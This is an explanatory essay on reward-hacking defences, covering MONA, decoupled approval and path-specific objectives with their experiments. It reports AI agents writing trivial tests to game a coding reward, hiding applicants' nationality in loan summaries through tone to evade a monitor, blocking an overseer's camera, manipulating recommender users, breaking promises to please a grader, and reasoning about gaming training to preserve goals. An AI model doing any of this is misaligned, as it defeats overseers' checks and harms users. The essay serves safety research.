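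Since training counts only one step, the agent's ability to plan depends on the approver. The theory assumes the person knows the world well enough that the action they approve of most is the best one in the long run. In the apple task, the approver had already learned to solve the problem by training on the true reward. The high scores therefore show that the agent can learn from good approval, but not that people could provide it.

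Ratings also take a lot of human time. The agents trained for roughly 100 million steps, and a person rating one step per second would need more than three years without a break to rate them all. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this, but they cite related methods that learned to play Atari Bowling and simple Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback.

Decoupling makes each rating harder to give. The agent doesn't carry out the action it asks about, so the person has to imagine the result and consider what the agent would do next. The approver in the experiments rated each action as if perfect play would follow, which overrates a risky move by an agent that is likely to make a mistake afterward. Uesato and colleagues say that approval should ideally reflect the agent's current skill, but then people would have to revise their standards throughout training.

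People would find it easier to rate larger actions, such as going to a particular room, than individual motor commands. But a single large action can contain a complete plan for tampering. The one-step horizon doesn't protect against a plan that fits inside one step, so larger actions make decoupling more important.

Developers can save human effort by replacing the person with a model of their approval. Heath (2026, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*) tried this with a closely related method, which also combines a one-step horizon with far-sighted approval. The agent had to push one box into a hole without blocking the camera that watched it. With a perfect approver, it succeeded 99.9% of the time. With the best learned approver, it never blocked the camera but completed the task only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the drop mainly to short training, so the figure probably overstates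 how much a learned approver hurts performance.

Thumbs-up ratings from users cost even less, and developers can collect them continuously, but they come from the people the system influences. Paid reviewers who don't use the system avoid that problem, though they have to judge what would be good for someone else. A reviewer could approve the trainer's nudge to Diana and reject the conspiracy feed for Bob, but distinguishing good influence from bad then depends on the reviewer's judgement.

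If developers try to improve the approver's foresight by letting it base approval on how each action turned out, they can bring back the exploitation that the short horizon had removed, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) found in *MONA*.

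## Myopic optimization with far-sighted approval

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) also relies on an approver for foresight, but the approver rates the action the agent actually takes. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind train the agent to maximize its immediate reward plus the approver's forecast of how useful that step will be later. MONA is therefore an alternative to the third option, because the agent does not optimize over a long horizon and later benefits count only if the approver predicts them.

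### One step of reward plus a forecast

An agent can earn reward for behavior its designers don't want. It can do this in a single step, as when a chatbot flatters a user and gets a good rating, or over several steps, as when an agent disables a sensor and later earns reward because the sensor is off. Farquhar and colleagues count an exploit as multi-step if at least two of its steps are necessary and neither is enough alone. MONA addresses only multi-step exploits, which are harder to detect because the early steps can spoil the evaluation of the later ones.

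Let r(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s. At step k, ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the expected value of

r(sₖ, aₖ) + γ r(sₖ₊₁, aₖ₊₁) + γ² r(sₖ₊₂, aₖ₊₂) + …

while MONA maximizes

r(sₖ, aₖ) + A(sₖ, aₖ).

The approval A can come from a person, a trained model or a hand-written rule. It can also come from a research project that takes far longer than the agent's step, because training can use ratings collected offline. But it must not depend on what happened after the agent acted.

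Farquhar and colleagues prove their main theorem with the path test for control incentives. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, a path runs from the action through each later state to that state's reward, so the agent has a control incentive on every later state and reward. Under MONA, the only rewards in the diagram are the immediate one and the approval. The agent has a control incentive on those two and on the state its action immediately produces, but on nothing later. They regard the recommender rewarded on a model of users' original opinions as a special case of MONA, in which the forecast replaces the real reward entirely.

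The theorem does not rule out flattery, since the agent has an incentive to control the approval itself. A chatbot gets higher approval if its reply makes the overseer wrongly expect good results, and Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot solve sycophancy. They add that letting the agent argue for its action before the overseer rates it can make such exploits more likely.

The approver also has to want the right thing. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval perfectly forecasts the reward that the best policy would later collect, MONA finds a policy that is optimal over the full horizon. This shows that a one-step agent can be fully competent, but the result also holds when the reward is faulty. In the conspiracy example, suppose an overseer forecasts Bob's real-time ratings over three steps. Exposing him to the conspiracy theory is worth −100 now plus a forecast of 200,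 for a total of 100, and leaving him alone is worth 10 plus a forecast of 20, for a total of 30. The one-step agent exposes him, as the long-horizon agent did. MONA protects Bob only if the overseer fails to foresee the conversion or disapproves of it.

### Code, loans and a camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Two of the settings used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on two-step tasks. In those two, both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also reinforced the first.

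In the coding task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem. A second copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The model then wrote a program, and its score was the share of its own tests that the program passed, with a small penalty for length. Since Gemini already solved such problems well, the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement in training.

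After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. When the task was to write a program that sorts a list, it tested only a list already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agent scored higher on the training reward and lower on a separate set of good tests. Both agents tried trivial tests during training, but MONA did not reinforce them, because a trivial test scores no better than a thorough one at the first step and raises the reward only at the second.

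In the loan task, which was about hidden information, the model summarized a loan application, and a monitor penalized any reference to the applicant's nationality. The model then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and their nationality, English or Welsh, every time. With +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.4.

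The ordinary agent scored well above 0.4 and almost never set off the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. In one summary, it wrote that a Welsh woman who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 had a very low ratio of debt to income. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that she had very little disposable income. Changing the nationality across the data sharply reduced the ordinary agent's score, so its decisions depended on nationality. The change made no difference to the MONA agent, which scored about 0.4.

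The third setting was the camera game, played on a 4×4 board. Each box pushed into the hole earns 1 point, and each move subtracts 0.01. The camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so the designers expect the agent to push in only one. An agent that first blocks the camera with one box can score with both. Here Farquhar and colleagues could vary the horizon, and they computed the approval from a policy that always behaves as intended, adding random noise to imitate a fallible overseer.

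With accurate approval, the one-step agent did what the designers wanted, and the longer an agent's horizon, the more it blocked the camera. With noisy approval, short-horizon agents failed at the task and needed a longer horizon to succeed. Even with a lot of noise, though, some horizons gave good results without the exploit. When blocking the camera took more boxes, agents stayed safe at longer horizons. Designers can't rely on this, because they don't know in advance how many steps an undiscovered exploit will take.

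MONA could also remove the exploit once an agent had learned it. When training started from a policy that always blocked the camera, MONA restored the intended behavior in about as many steps as it took to learn that behavior from scratch.

Heath confirmed the contrast using DeepMind's released results, without repeating the full training. The table shows those results alongside his run with a learned approver.

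| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA, perfect approver | MONA, best learned approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited the blocked camera | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Behaved as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | about 1 million | about 1 million | 1,536 |

The learned approver used two simple classifiers, one estimating the chance of intended behavior and the other the chance of the exploit, and the approval was the difference between them. The zero exploit rate with this approver is weak evidence of safety. Most of Heath's configurations had a single run, and as he points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to use the exploit. Longer training might recover the intended behavior or bring back the exploit.

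### When approval depends on outcomes

One way to get better forecasts is to try the action and see what follows. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task by replacing the monitor's rating of each summary with the result of a trial run. A frozen copy of the model read the summary and made the loan decision, and the correctness of that decision became the approval for the summary. Training still optimized only one step at a time, and the frozen copy was never updated.

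The exploit came back, with the agent writing harsher summaries for English applicants. The frozen model rejected those applicants because of the summaries, and the correct rejections raised the agent's approval. The one-step horizon had removed the agent's reason to cooperate with its later self, but not its reason to influence the next decision-maker. The agent didn't need a secret code, because a discouraging summary makes any reader less inclined to lend money.

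The ordinary agent in the main experiment seems to have started the same way. When Farquhar and colleagues gave its summaries to a frozen model, that model at first did nearly as well as the agent. The gap widened later in training, which suggests that the agent had learned to pass information between its two steps in a form the frozen model could read less well.

A recommender raises the same problem when a user makes the next decision. In the panda example, reading one panda post makes people click every later one. Suppose a one-step recommender chooses only the first of five posts, and its approval is the expected number of clicks when a frozen recommender chooses the other four.

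| First post | The frozen recommender continues with cats | The frozen recommender continues with pandas |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.97 | 1.30 |
| Panda | 0.78 | 2.00 |

If the frozen recommender shows pandas, the one-step recommender opens with a panda and gets credit for converting the reader. It does this without planning the conversion, because the trial run already accounts for the later steps. If the frozen recommender shows cats, converting the reader earns no credit and the exploit disappears. The safety of this kind of approval therefore depends on what the frozen recommender happens to do.

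Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest is for overseers to predict how they would finish the task themselves and approve only actions that would help them do it. This is restrictive, since people can judge many plans that they couldn't carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect that overseers should often predict an action's value assuming the agent continues the task, without watching what it does. Asking a stronger forecaster is riskier. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality in a loan summary and correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would then unknowingly reward the trick. The most outcome-dependent method is to play out the whole task and rate each action by the final reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

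### What MONA gives up

MONA will almost always collect less reward than an ordinary agent with the same reward function. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the loss with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, whose 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who mistook such a move for a blunder would give it low approval, so MONA would have great difficulty learning it. Similarly, a MONA tutor could teach a long course of lessons that teachers understand, but it would not discover a method that no teacher expects to work.

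The loss is limited if the approval is an accurate forecast of how much reward an expert would collect from the next state onward. MONA then does at least as well as that expert, and possibly better, because it can improve on the expert's choice at every step, whereas imitation would only match the expert.

Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback because some of the strategies nobody understands are harmful. In 2025 they did not recommend MONA for existing systems because they thought more monitoring was a better first step. They would use MONA where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all, because ordinary training against a monitor can teach an agent to evade it, much as weak antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

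The designer also has to choose the size of a step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately. For an assistant that talks to people, this step could be very small, because a single persuasive reply can change someone's mind.

### Training incentives and learned goals

The theorem describes what training rewards, which doesn't determine what the trained model will try to do. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA agent could still carry out multi-step exploits, for instance if its developers gave it a character inclined to do so. In two of their experiments, behavior didn't follow the incentive. In one loan experiment, they accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the model gained by mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still left it out and conveyed it through tone, probably because the model was already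 disinclined to mention nationality before this training. In an abandoned auction experiment, two agents could have earned more by taking turns winning at very low prices. They tried this during training and their rewards rose, but they went back to bidding against each other.

Part of the explanation is that a control incentive requires a causal path, while training can strengthen anything that tends to accompany reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be 1 if a response shows some trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let ω be the response's probability after a training update divided by its probability before. The change in how common the trait is equals

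Cov(ω, s),

the covariance of the two. If the responses that training makes more likely also tend to show the trait, the trait spreads, whether or not it did anything to earn the reward. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, the reward depended only on a hidden quality score. A trait that tended to occur in good answers became more common, and one that tended to occur in bad answers became rarer.

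They then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a hint from the user in each question. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Models whose training hints were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint in later tests. A weak model choosing among four options could expect to score better by following such hints, so the reward indirectly favored doing so. Each question took a single answer, so the habit formed even with a one-step horizon. A MONA agent could likewise acquire a confident tone that gradually makes users more deferential, if the replies its overseer approves of also tend to be confident.

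Two models can also behave identically in training but have different goals. An agent that aims for approval gets as much of it as one that shares the overseer's aims, as long as the actions that earn approval also serve those aims. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell such models apart. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described the grader, the automated process that scores the model, as rewarding finished tasks, and OpenAI's leadership as preferring honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies a task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

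They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%. More training made the model's honesty depend more on what it believed the grader wanted. A model like this, trained on its own users' approval, would have reason to find out what they approve of and supply it, which is close to sycophancy.

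A model rewarded for only one step can still think further ahead. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026), of the safety lab Apollo Research, read transcripts from routine tests of the language model GLM-5.3. They noticed that it occasionally considered, without prompting, how its answers might be used to train later models, and sometimes reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced and become more likely in future. They think this grew out of reasoning about graders during reinforcement learning. OpenAI has described such reasoning becoming so elaborate by the end of training that researchers had trouble telling whether a model thought it was in training.

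GLM-5.3 appeared to be protecting what it took to be its developers' goals. A model with other goals could reason in the same way, giving the approved answer during training to keep its goals from being changed and pursuing them afterward. MONA would not correct this, because it reinforces the approved answer. None of these studies trained a model with MONA, so they don't show how often one-step training would produce such reasoning.

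Researchers have begun to measure how training spreads such traits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a formal method for identifying which training pressures make a trait more common. Højmark and Newman want evaluators to search transcripts from throughout training, because a model that hides its goals by the end of training may look well behaved.

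## Path-specific objectives

MONA removes an agent's incentive to influence anything beyond the next state, even when its designers would welcome that influence. A path-specific objective keeps the agent's long horizon and withholds credit only for effects that pass through parts of the world the designers have chosen beforehand, such as a user's preferences. Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed it in 2022, three years before MONA. Carey and Everitt had also worked on the frozen user model, which the new objective generalized along with several other designs.

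### Delicate state

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt divide the state of the world into a robust part, S, and a delicate part, Z. Designers can write a sensible reward for robust state, such as the bandwidth that a site's recommendations use. Delicate state, such as a person's political views, is "subtle", meaning hard to specify a reward for, and "manipulable", meaning that deliberate action on it can easily do harm.

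A state can be subtle for several reasons. People may not agree on how to rank its possible values, or it may be wrong to write a ranking down, as it would be for a company to rank its users' political views. Designers may have a ranking in mind but not trust themselves to code it correctly. If the delicate state is the reward program itself, designers can't enforce a penalty for tampering, because an agent that rewrites the program can delete the penalty too. Rewarding changes to a state can also create legal problems, since a trading agent rewarded for moving a share price may be breaking the law. Finally, designers sometimes leave something out of the reward to keep jobs separate, just as judges apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

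Leaving Z out of the reward function isn't enough, because Z affects S. An agent rewarded only for a clean river still gains by turning people into campaigners. The designers also have to remove the incentive to use Z as a means. Even then, the agent is safe only if Z is stable, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad when the agent has no incentive to cause them. The paper compares a stable Z to a puzzle box, which comes apart easily if you press the right spots but survives random fumbling, or even use as a mallet.

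Software engineers make a similar distinction between safety and security. Requiring people to type a project's name before they delete it prevents accidents but doesn't stop an intruder, while requiring a secret password does both. Path-specific objectives suit things that are safe in this sense but not secure.

### Effects along some paths and not others

The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined path-specific effects in 2001 to measure how much of a cause's effect occurs through a particular causal path. Suppose a site can send a reader either news or outrage posts for a week, and the outrage posts harden her political views. Her clicks depend on both the posts and her views.

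| Posts | Clicks with the views that news would leave her with | Clicks with hardened views |
|---|---|---|
| News | 4 | 2 |
| Outrage | 3 | 9 |

Only two of the four cells can happen. If she gets news, she clicks 4 times. If she gets outrage posts, her views harden and she clicks 9 times. The total effect of switching from news to outrage is therefore 5 extra clicks.

If the posts switch to outrage but her views stay where news would have left them, clicks fall from 4 to 3, so the effect that does not pass through her views is −1. If the posts stay news but her views harden, clicks fall from 4 to 2, so the effect that passes only through her views is −2. These effects add up to −3, while the total effect is 5. The other 8 clicks come from combining the two changes, because outrage posts do well with readers they have hardened.

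The designer therefore has to decide which paths count, because "the part of the effect that goes through her preferences" is not a single quantity that can be subtracted from the total. Farquhar and colleagues count only the paths that avoid the delicate state, which excludes the gain from the combination along with everything else that passes through that state.

Pearl's general method starts by choosing a default action and which arrows in the causal diagram to count. Each variable then responds to its inputs as usual, except that inputs along uncounted arrows take the values they would have had under the default action. The path-specific effect is the difference between the resulting outcome and the outcome under the default action.

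### The objective and its guarantee

To apply this over many steps, Farquhar and colleagues take one decision at a time. The agent considers an action a at step t and assumes that it will follow its current policy π afterwards. The uncounted arrows are all those that run into later delicate states from the agent's actions or from robust state. Their Proposition 1 states that, apart from a constant, the path-specific effect of a then equals the expected value of

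R(S′ₜ₊₁, Z̄ₜ₊₁) + R(S′ₜ₊₂, Z̄ₜ₊₂) + … + R(S′ₘ, Z̄ₘ).

Here Z̄ is the course the delicate state would have taken under the default action, and S′ is the course the robust state takes under a and π when the delicate state follows Z̄. The formula leaves out the reward's dependence on the action itself. The constant is the expected return under the default, which is the same whatever the agent does and so doesn't affect its choice. In the example, outrage posts score 3 and news scores 4, so the agent sends news.

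The other half of the proposition is that the agent has no control incentive on the delicate state, Z. Removing the uncounted arrows leaves no directed path from the agent's decision to Z, so the path test rules out the incentive. An agent that maximizes the path-specific score in the real world behaves exactly like one that maximizes ordinary reward in the edited world, so its incentives are those in the edited diagram. The uncounted arrows still exist in the real world, so the agent's posts still change readers.

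This goes further than current-reward-function optimization, which fixes a person's ratings but not her behavior. A path-specific objective also uses Z̄ to calculate what happens to the river, so the agent gets credit only for any campaigning people would have done anyway.

Helpful influence on a delicate variable also earns no credit. If the designers class a pupil's interest in a subject as delicate, a tutor scored on exam results gains nothing by making the subject interesting.

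### Choosing the baseline

The designers have to supply Z̄, which requires a default action and a way to estimate what would follow from it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three kinds of baseline.

| Baseline | How the delicate state develops in the calculation | What the designers need |
|---|---|---|
| Default policy | As it would if a trusted policy acted from now on | A good simulation of the whole system |
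| Assumed drift | By a fixed rule for how it changes on its own | Knowledge of its natural course |
| Frozen | It keeps its present value | A record of that value, and reason to expect little change |
| None (ordinary training) | As it actually develops | Nothing extra, but the control incentive stays |

They regard the default policy as the most principled choice and the other two as approximations. Whichever baseline the designers pick, it must not depend on anything downstream of the agent's action. A designer who estimated a reader's "natural" views from what she browsed after seeing the agent's posts would reintroduce the path that the method removed.

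The baseline also shouldn't depend on the agent's own current policy, because the standard proofs that training settles on a solution then no longer apply. Taylor's rule for ignoring a channel uses the agent's own behavior as its baseline, which can give awkward results. In a ten-step version of the paperclip game, a person presses the shutdown button once the agent has made eight paperclips. The agent could make seven and stop, but a commenter on *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* calculates that the rule leads it to randomize between making paperclips until the button is pressed and making none, earning about 1.1 on average.

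Proposition 1 holds for any default, including a bad one. Suppose the site in the example takes its existing recommender as the default, and that recommender sends outrage posts. The calculation then holds the reader's views at "hardened" whatever the agent does. Outrage scores 9 and news scores 2, so the agent sends outrage, even though it provably has no control incentive on her views. The proposition guarantees only that the agent has nothing to gain from moving people away from the baseline, which depends on the choice of default.

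### Earlier proposals as special cases

Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier methods amount to path-specific objectives with particular choices of delicate state and baseline.

| Method | Delicate state | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen user model | The user's opinions | Frozen at their original value |
| Current-reward-function optimization | The reward function | Frozen at its present value |
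| Counterfactual reward functions | The reward function | A harmless default policy |
| Decoupled approval | The mechanism that delivers the rating | Another sample from the agent's own policy |
| Context swapping | Not separated from the rest of the state | Other copies of the environment, used in rotation |
| Ignoring a channel | The chosen channel | The agent's own distribution over actions |

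The match is loosest for context swapping, which keeps reusing copies of the environment that have drifted apart.

The work on reward tampering assumes that the delicate state has no direct effect on the robust state, which is plausible for a file of reward settings but not for a person. The general version does not need this assumption, but it and all the methods in the table do need to assume stability. Farquhar and colleagues note that the earlier papers had not acknowledged the stability assumption.

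### What experiments cannot measure

Trials on users cannot, in general, measure path-specific effects beyond a single time step. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl showed in 2005 that measurement fails if the action affects a variable that then affects the outcome along both a path that counts and a path that doesn't. Long-horizon problems nearly always contain such a variable. For example, the robust state one step ahead influences later rewards both directly and through the delicate state. The calculation needs this variable to have two values at once, the one it takes under the action and the one it would have taken under the default.

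Suppose a site can show a reader a video at the start of the evening instead of the default article. After either one, half of all readers stay. Readers who stay develop a taste for the site's humor, and the designers class this taste as delicate. At the end of the evening, a reader clicks on a joke only if she has stayed and has the taste. The path-specific score for the video combines whether the reader stays after the video with the taste she would have had after the article.

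If the same people would stay after either opening, half of all readers click in this calculation. If the video keeps exactly the people the article would have lost, nobody clicks, because nobody who stays has the taste. A trial that randomly shows each reader the video or the article cannot distinguish these cases, because in both, half of each group stays and half of each group clicks. Adding more readers would not help, because each reader can start a given evening with only one of the two.

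Farquhar and colleagues therefore compute the score in simulation. The programmer of a simulator decides how randomness works and can assume, for instance, that a reader's response to the video is independent of her response to the article. Under that assumption, the video scores one click per four readers. The assumption is doubtful for real people, if only because some have more free time than others, which could affect both responses. Without it, the trial shows only that the score is between zero and one click per two readers, which may not be precise enough to choose an opening.

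The missing combination is also a problem for an agent that learns from data. In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman vary their game example so that a new player who loses to an opponent with a flashy mace both overrates the mace and starts learning how to use one. A player who loses to a longsword does neither. The objective depends on what a player would buy if she had started learning to use a mace but kept her original ranking of the weapons, and the data include no such player.

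One model ties purchases to the ranking and predicts that she buys the cheaper longsword. Another ties purchases to what she has learned and predicts that she buys the mace. Both fit every match on record. If the agent learns the second model, it pushes the mace just as it would have under its original objective. With enough players there will be exceptions, such as an artist who learns about the mace and buys it for its looks, not caring which weapon is stronger. The agent may then base its treatment of every player on that artist.

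### Barging past a stranger

Farquhar and colleagues' smallest test sets aside the estimation problems. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route takes too long and gives a small reward. A person is standing on the short route, beside a river, and the agent can push them into the water. The person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
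|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | 1 point, end | 1 point, end |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | 10 points, end |
| Barge | Person goes into the river, 0 points | Person stays in the river, 0 points |

An ordinary agent barges, then takes the short way and earns 10 points. The path-specific agent in this test has a frozen baseline, so it evaluates its options as if the person will stay where they are now. With the person on the path, it calculates that the short way is never worthwhile, even after barging, so it takes the long way.

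Farquhar and colleagues also tried an agent that takes a random action 10% of the time. They judged all the agents by their actual reward and by a corrected reward that subtracts 11 points for barging. In a game this simple, a designer could have written that penalty into the reward. The method is for cases where nobody knows what the penalty should be, and the corrected reward is used to check the result.

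| Agent | What it does | Actual reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, 10% random actions | Usually takes the long way, but uses the short way after an accident | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The error-prone agent sometimes knocks the person into the river by mistake. At its next decision, the frozen baseline has the person in the river, so the short way is worth 10 and the agent takes it. Farquhar and colleagues consider this desirable in many cases, because the harm is already done and the agent may as well adapt. Taking the long way after an accident would give a corrected reward of −10, against −1 for the short way.

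I find this less reassuring when the delicate state is a person's mind. Suppose the errand repeats every day and nobody helps the person out of the water. The agent acts at random one time in ten, and one in three of those actions is a barge, so the daily chance of an accident is about one in thirty. After thirty days, there is about a 64% chance that the person is in the river. Once the person is in the river, the agent collects 10 points a day. It didn't plan the push, but it has no reason to undo it, because each morning its calculation starts from wherever the person is.

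The other baselines reset in the same way, because Farquhar and colleagues define them as forecasts from the current state. For example, a recommender's best-scoring post each day might shift a reader's views slightly, when the default would have left them unchanged. That day's objective doesn't reward the shift, but the next day's calculation starts from her new views, and a slightly stronger post may now score best. After a year her views may be far from where they started, although the recommender had no incentive on any single day to move them there.

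A baseline that started on a reader's first day and never reset would stop the recommender from profiting from the drift in her preferences. But the recommender would also keep serving the preferences she would have had under that baseline, just as the system with the counterfactual reward function kept offering cheap clothes to a shopper who had read about the factories.

### Slower drift in a simulated recommender

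Farquhar and colleagues ran a larger test with the simulated users that Krueger and colleagues had built to study population-based training, an outer loop that replaces the worst networks with copies of the best. They classed users' interests as delicate and their loyalty to the site as robust, reasoning that a site shouldn't try to change what people like but may earn return visits with good service.

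They then changed the score that decides which networks to copy, so that each network's clicks were computed as if users' interests had followed a baseline. The frozen baseline kept users' initial interests. The default-policy baseline simulated how interests would have changed under random recommendations. The assumed-drift baseline slightly strengthened each user's preference for their favorite type of article at every step.

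Over 100 random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in users' interests compared with unmodified training, and the default-policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy barely fell. Loyalty changed about as fast as before, as the researchers intended, since they had left it unprotected. The extra computation lengthened training by less than 15%.

Users' interests still drifted under path-specific training, which removed the reward for causing drift but not the drift that comes with predicting well. Even random recommendations changed interests somewhat. By the paper's definition, users' interests in this simulation are not stable.

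The favorable results also depend on access that no real site has. The simulator stores every user's interests as numbers and can easily rerun history with random recommendations. On a real site, the designers would have to infer interests from clicks and guess the rest. In his doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) mentions one set of assumptions under which interests can be inferred from gradual shifts in behavior over long sequences of interaction.

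Classifying loyalty as robust was both a moral and a technical choice. Some people return to a site because they are hooked on it, and an agent trained this way keeps its full incentive to hook them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what is delicate is a complicated ethical decision, and that it's often unclear how to divide the real world into variables.

### Not intending and not causing

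*Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, a post by Ward, Everitt and colleagues, explains that a path-specific agent doesn't try to influence people but doesn't try to avoid influencing them either. It therefore has no reason to stop a user from discovering a new interest. They concede that it also does nothing about echo chambers, which can form without anyone aiming for them.

To say that an agent influences someone on purpose, we need a definition of intent. Farquhar and colleagues follow Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, who define an agent as intending an outcome if it would have settled for a different plan had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) use a definition of this kind to infer the intentions of language models and reinforcement learning agents from their behavior.

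The test gives a strange result for an ordinary recommender that sends a reader outrage posts and collects 9 clicks. If her views had been certain to harden whatever it sent, news would have earned only 2 clicks, so the recommender would still have sent outrage posts. By this test, it did not intend to harden her views, even though outrage posts were worth sending only because they harden people.

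Carey adds a test that works in the other direction. The recommender intended to harden her views if, without their effect on those views, the outrage posts would have done no better than the alternative. They would have earned 3 clicks against 4 for news, so by this test the recommender did intend the hardening. Carey proves that both kinds of intent require a causal path from the decision through her views to the reward. A path-specific objective removes that path, so it rules out both.

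This still leaves what Carey calls an impact incentive. An agent has one if every optimal policy moves a variable away from where a baseline policy would have left it, for whatever reason. A causal diagram allows an impact incentive whenever the variable and the reward are both downstream of the decision. Any recommender meets this condition because its posts affect both the reader and her clicks, and it still does after the arrow between the reader's views and the reward is cut.

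The problem arises in the first example if outrage posts would draw 5 clicks, not 3, from a reader with her usual views. Outrage then has the higher path-specific score, 5 to 4, so the agent sends it, and her views harden exactly as they would have under an ordinary recommender. Farquhar and colleagues describe the same situation, where the content that interests a user most also happens to radicalize them. They call such changes incentivized side effects, link them to the correlations that Armstrong and Gorman had pointed out, and leave them to future work.

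### Why stability is hard to prove

The method depends on side effects like this one being rare or mild. One example of natural behavior that leads to a bad outcome is enough to show that a state is unstable, but stability is much harder to show because the state is manipulable by assumption, so at least some behavior harms it, and no proof can cover every way an agent might act. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that stability is a matter of degree that designers have to establish by observing each case.

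They suggest it might hold for two kinds of system. One is a system that designers can isolate, such as the program that computes a reward. The other is a system that already withstands competing pressures. Their example is political views, since most people can think for themselves despite being pushed in many directions.

I think the second suggestion is weaker than the first. People's views may hold up against many influences because those influences partly cancel out. But when a recommender uses one criterion to choose most of what someone reads every day, side effects that always push in the same direction can add up, even if they aren't deliberate. The puzzle box survives use as a mallet, but it hasn't been tested over ten years of such use.

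An example that Carey credits to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano also raises doubt about what counts as a side effect. If the modeler of a Q-learner in a two-step task treats the whole learner as the agent and reward as its goal, the agent has a control incentive on the next state. If the modeler instead treats only the component that picks the action with the highest Q-value as the agent, the Q-value becomes the goal, and the effect on the next state is only a side effect of maximizing it.

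The machine and its behavior are the same in both descriptions, and in both its influence on the next state may be finely tuned to reward. So the absence of a control incentive in a diagram doesn't guarantee that the influence is the untargeted kind that a stable state can withstand. Carey hopes more careful rules for drawing the diagrams, such as those of Kenton and colleagues, will reduce the ambiguity, but considers the question open.

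### When influence is the only route to reward

In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) tested path-specific objectives as a way to reduce lying. In their first game, a player who is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise chooses to defend or retreat. An opponent sees the choice and wants to attack only a weak player. The player gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

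If the player always defends, the opponent never attacks, and the player averages 2.9 points. If the player retreats when weak, the opponent attacks then, and the average falls to 2.8. Ordinary training therefore taught the player to bluff by defending even when weak. The path-specific version removed the arrow from the player's move to the opponent's decision. The player could then optimize only the point for making the suitable move, so it learned the honest policy of retreating when weak.

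In the second game, one player sees a number from 0 to 2 and sends a signal, and the other bets on the number. The signaler earns points only through the other player's bet. It usually earns more if the bet is right, but one time in ten it can earn more if the bet is wrong in a particular way. With the arrow removed, every signal was worth the same, so the signaler learned nothing, not even to report the number truthfully.

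Shielding, an alternative that accepts a new policy only after checking that it does not deceive, found the best honest policy in both games. It tested every possible situation, which is practical only in games this small. The games also have a single step and an opponent whose strategy never changes, so the results provide little evidence about long horizons.

None of the tests of path-specific training described here, including these two experiments, involves a language model. Ward and colleagues list two tasks for future work: extending the objectives to multiple time steps, and finding out how much they reduce manipulation in practice. For a chatbot, the designers would have to estimate what a user would have believed after some default reply, and decide which beliefs are delicate. The second game suggests that the choice of delicate beliefs matters a lot. Someone who asks a chatbot whether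 two medicines are safe together wants the answer to change what they believe and do. If the designers class all of the user's beliefs as delicate, the score leaves out most of the value of a correct answer as well as the value of a persuasive wrong one.

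## Penalizing preference shifts instead of ignoring them

The path-specific agent that Farquhar and colleagues propose is neither rewarded nor penalized for changing people's preferences. To build an agent that tries not to change them, designers have to penalize influence, which requires measuring it first.

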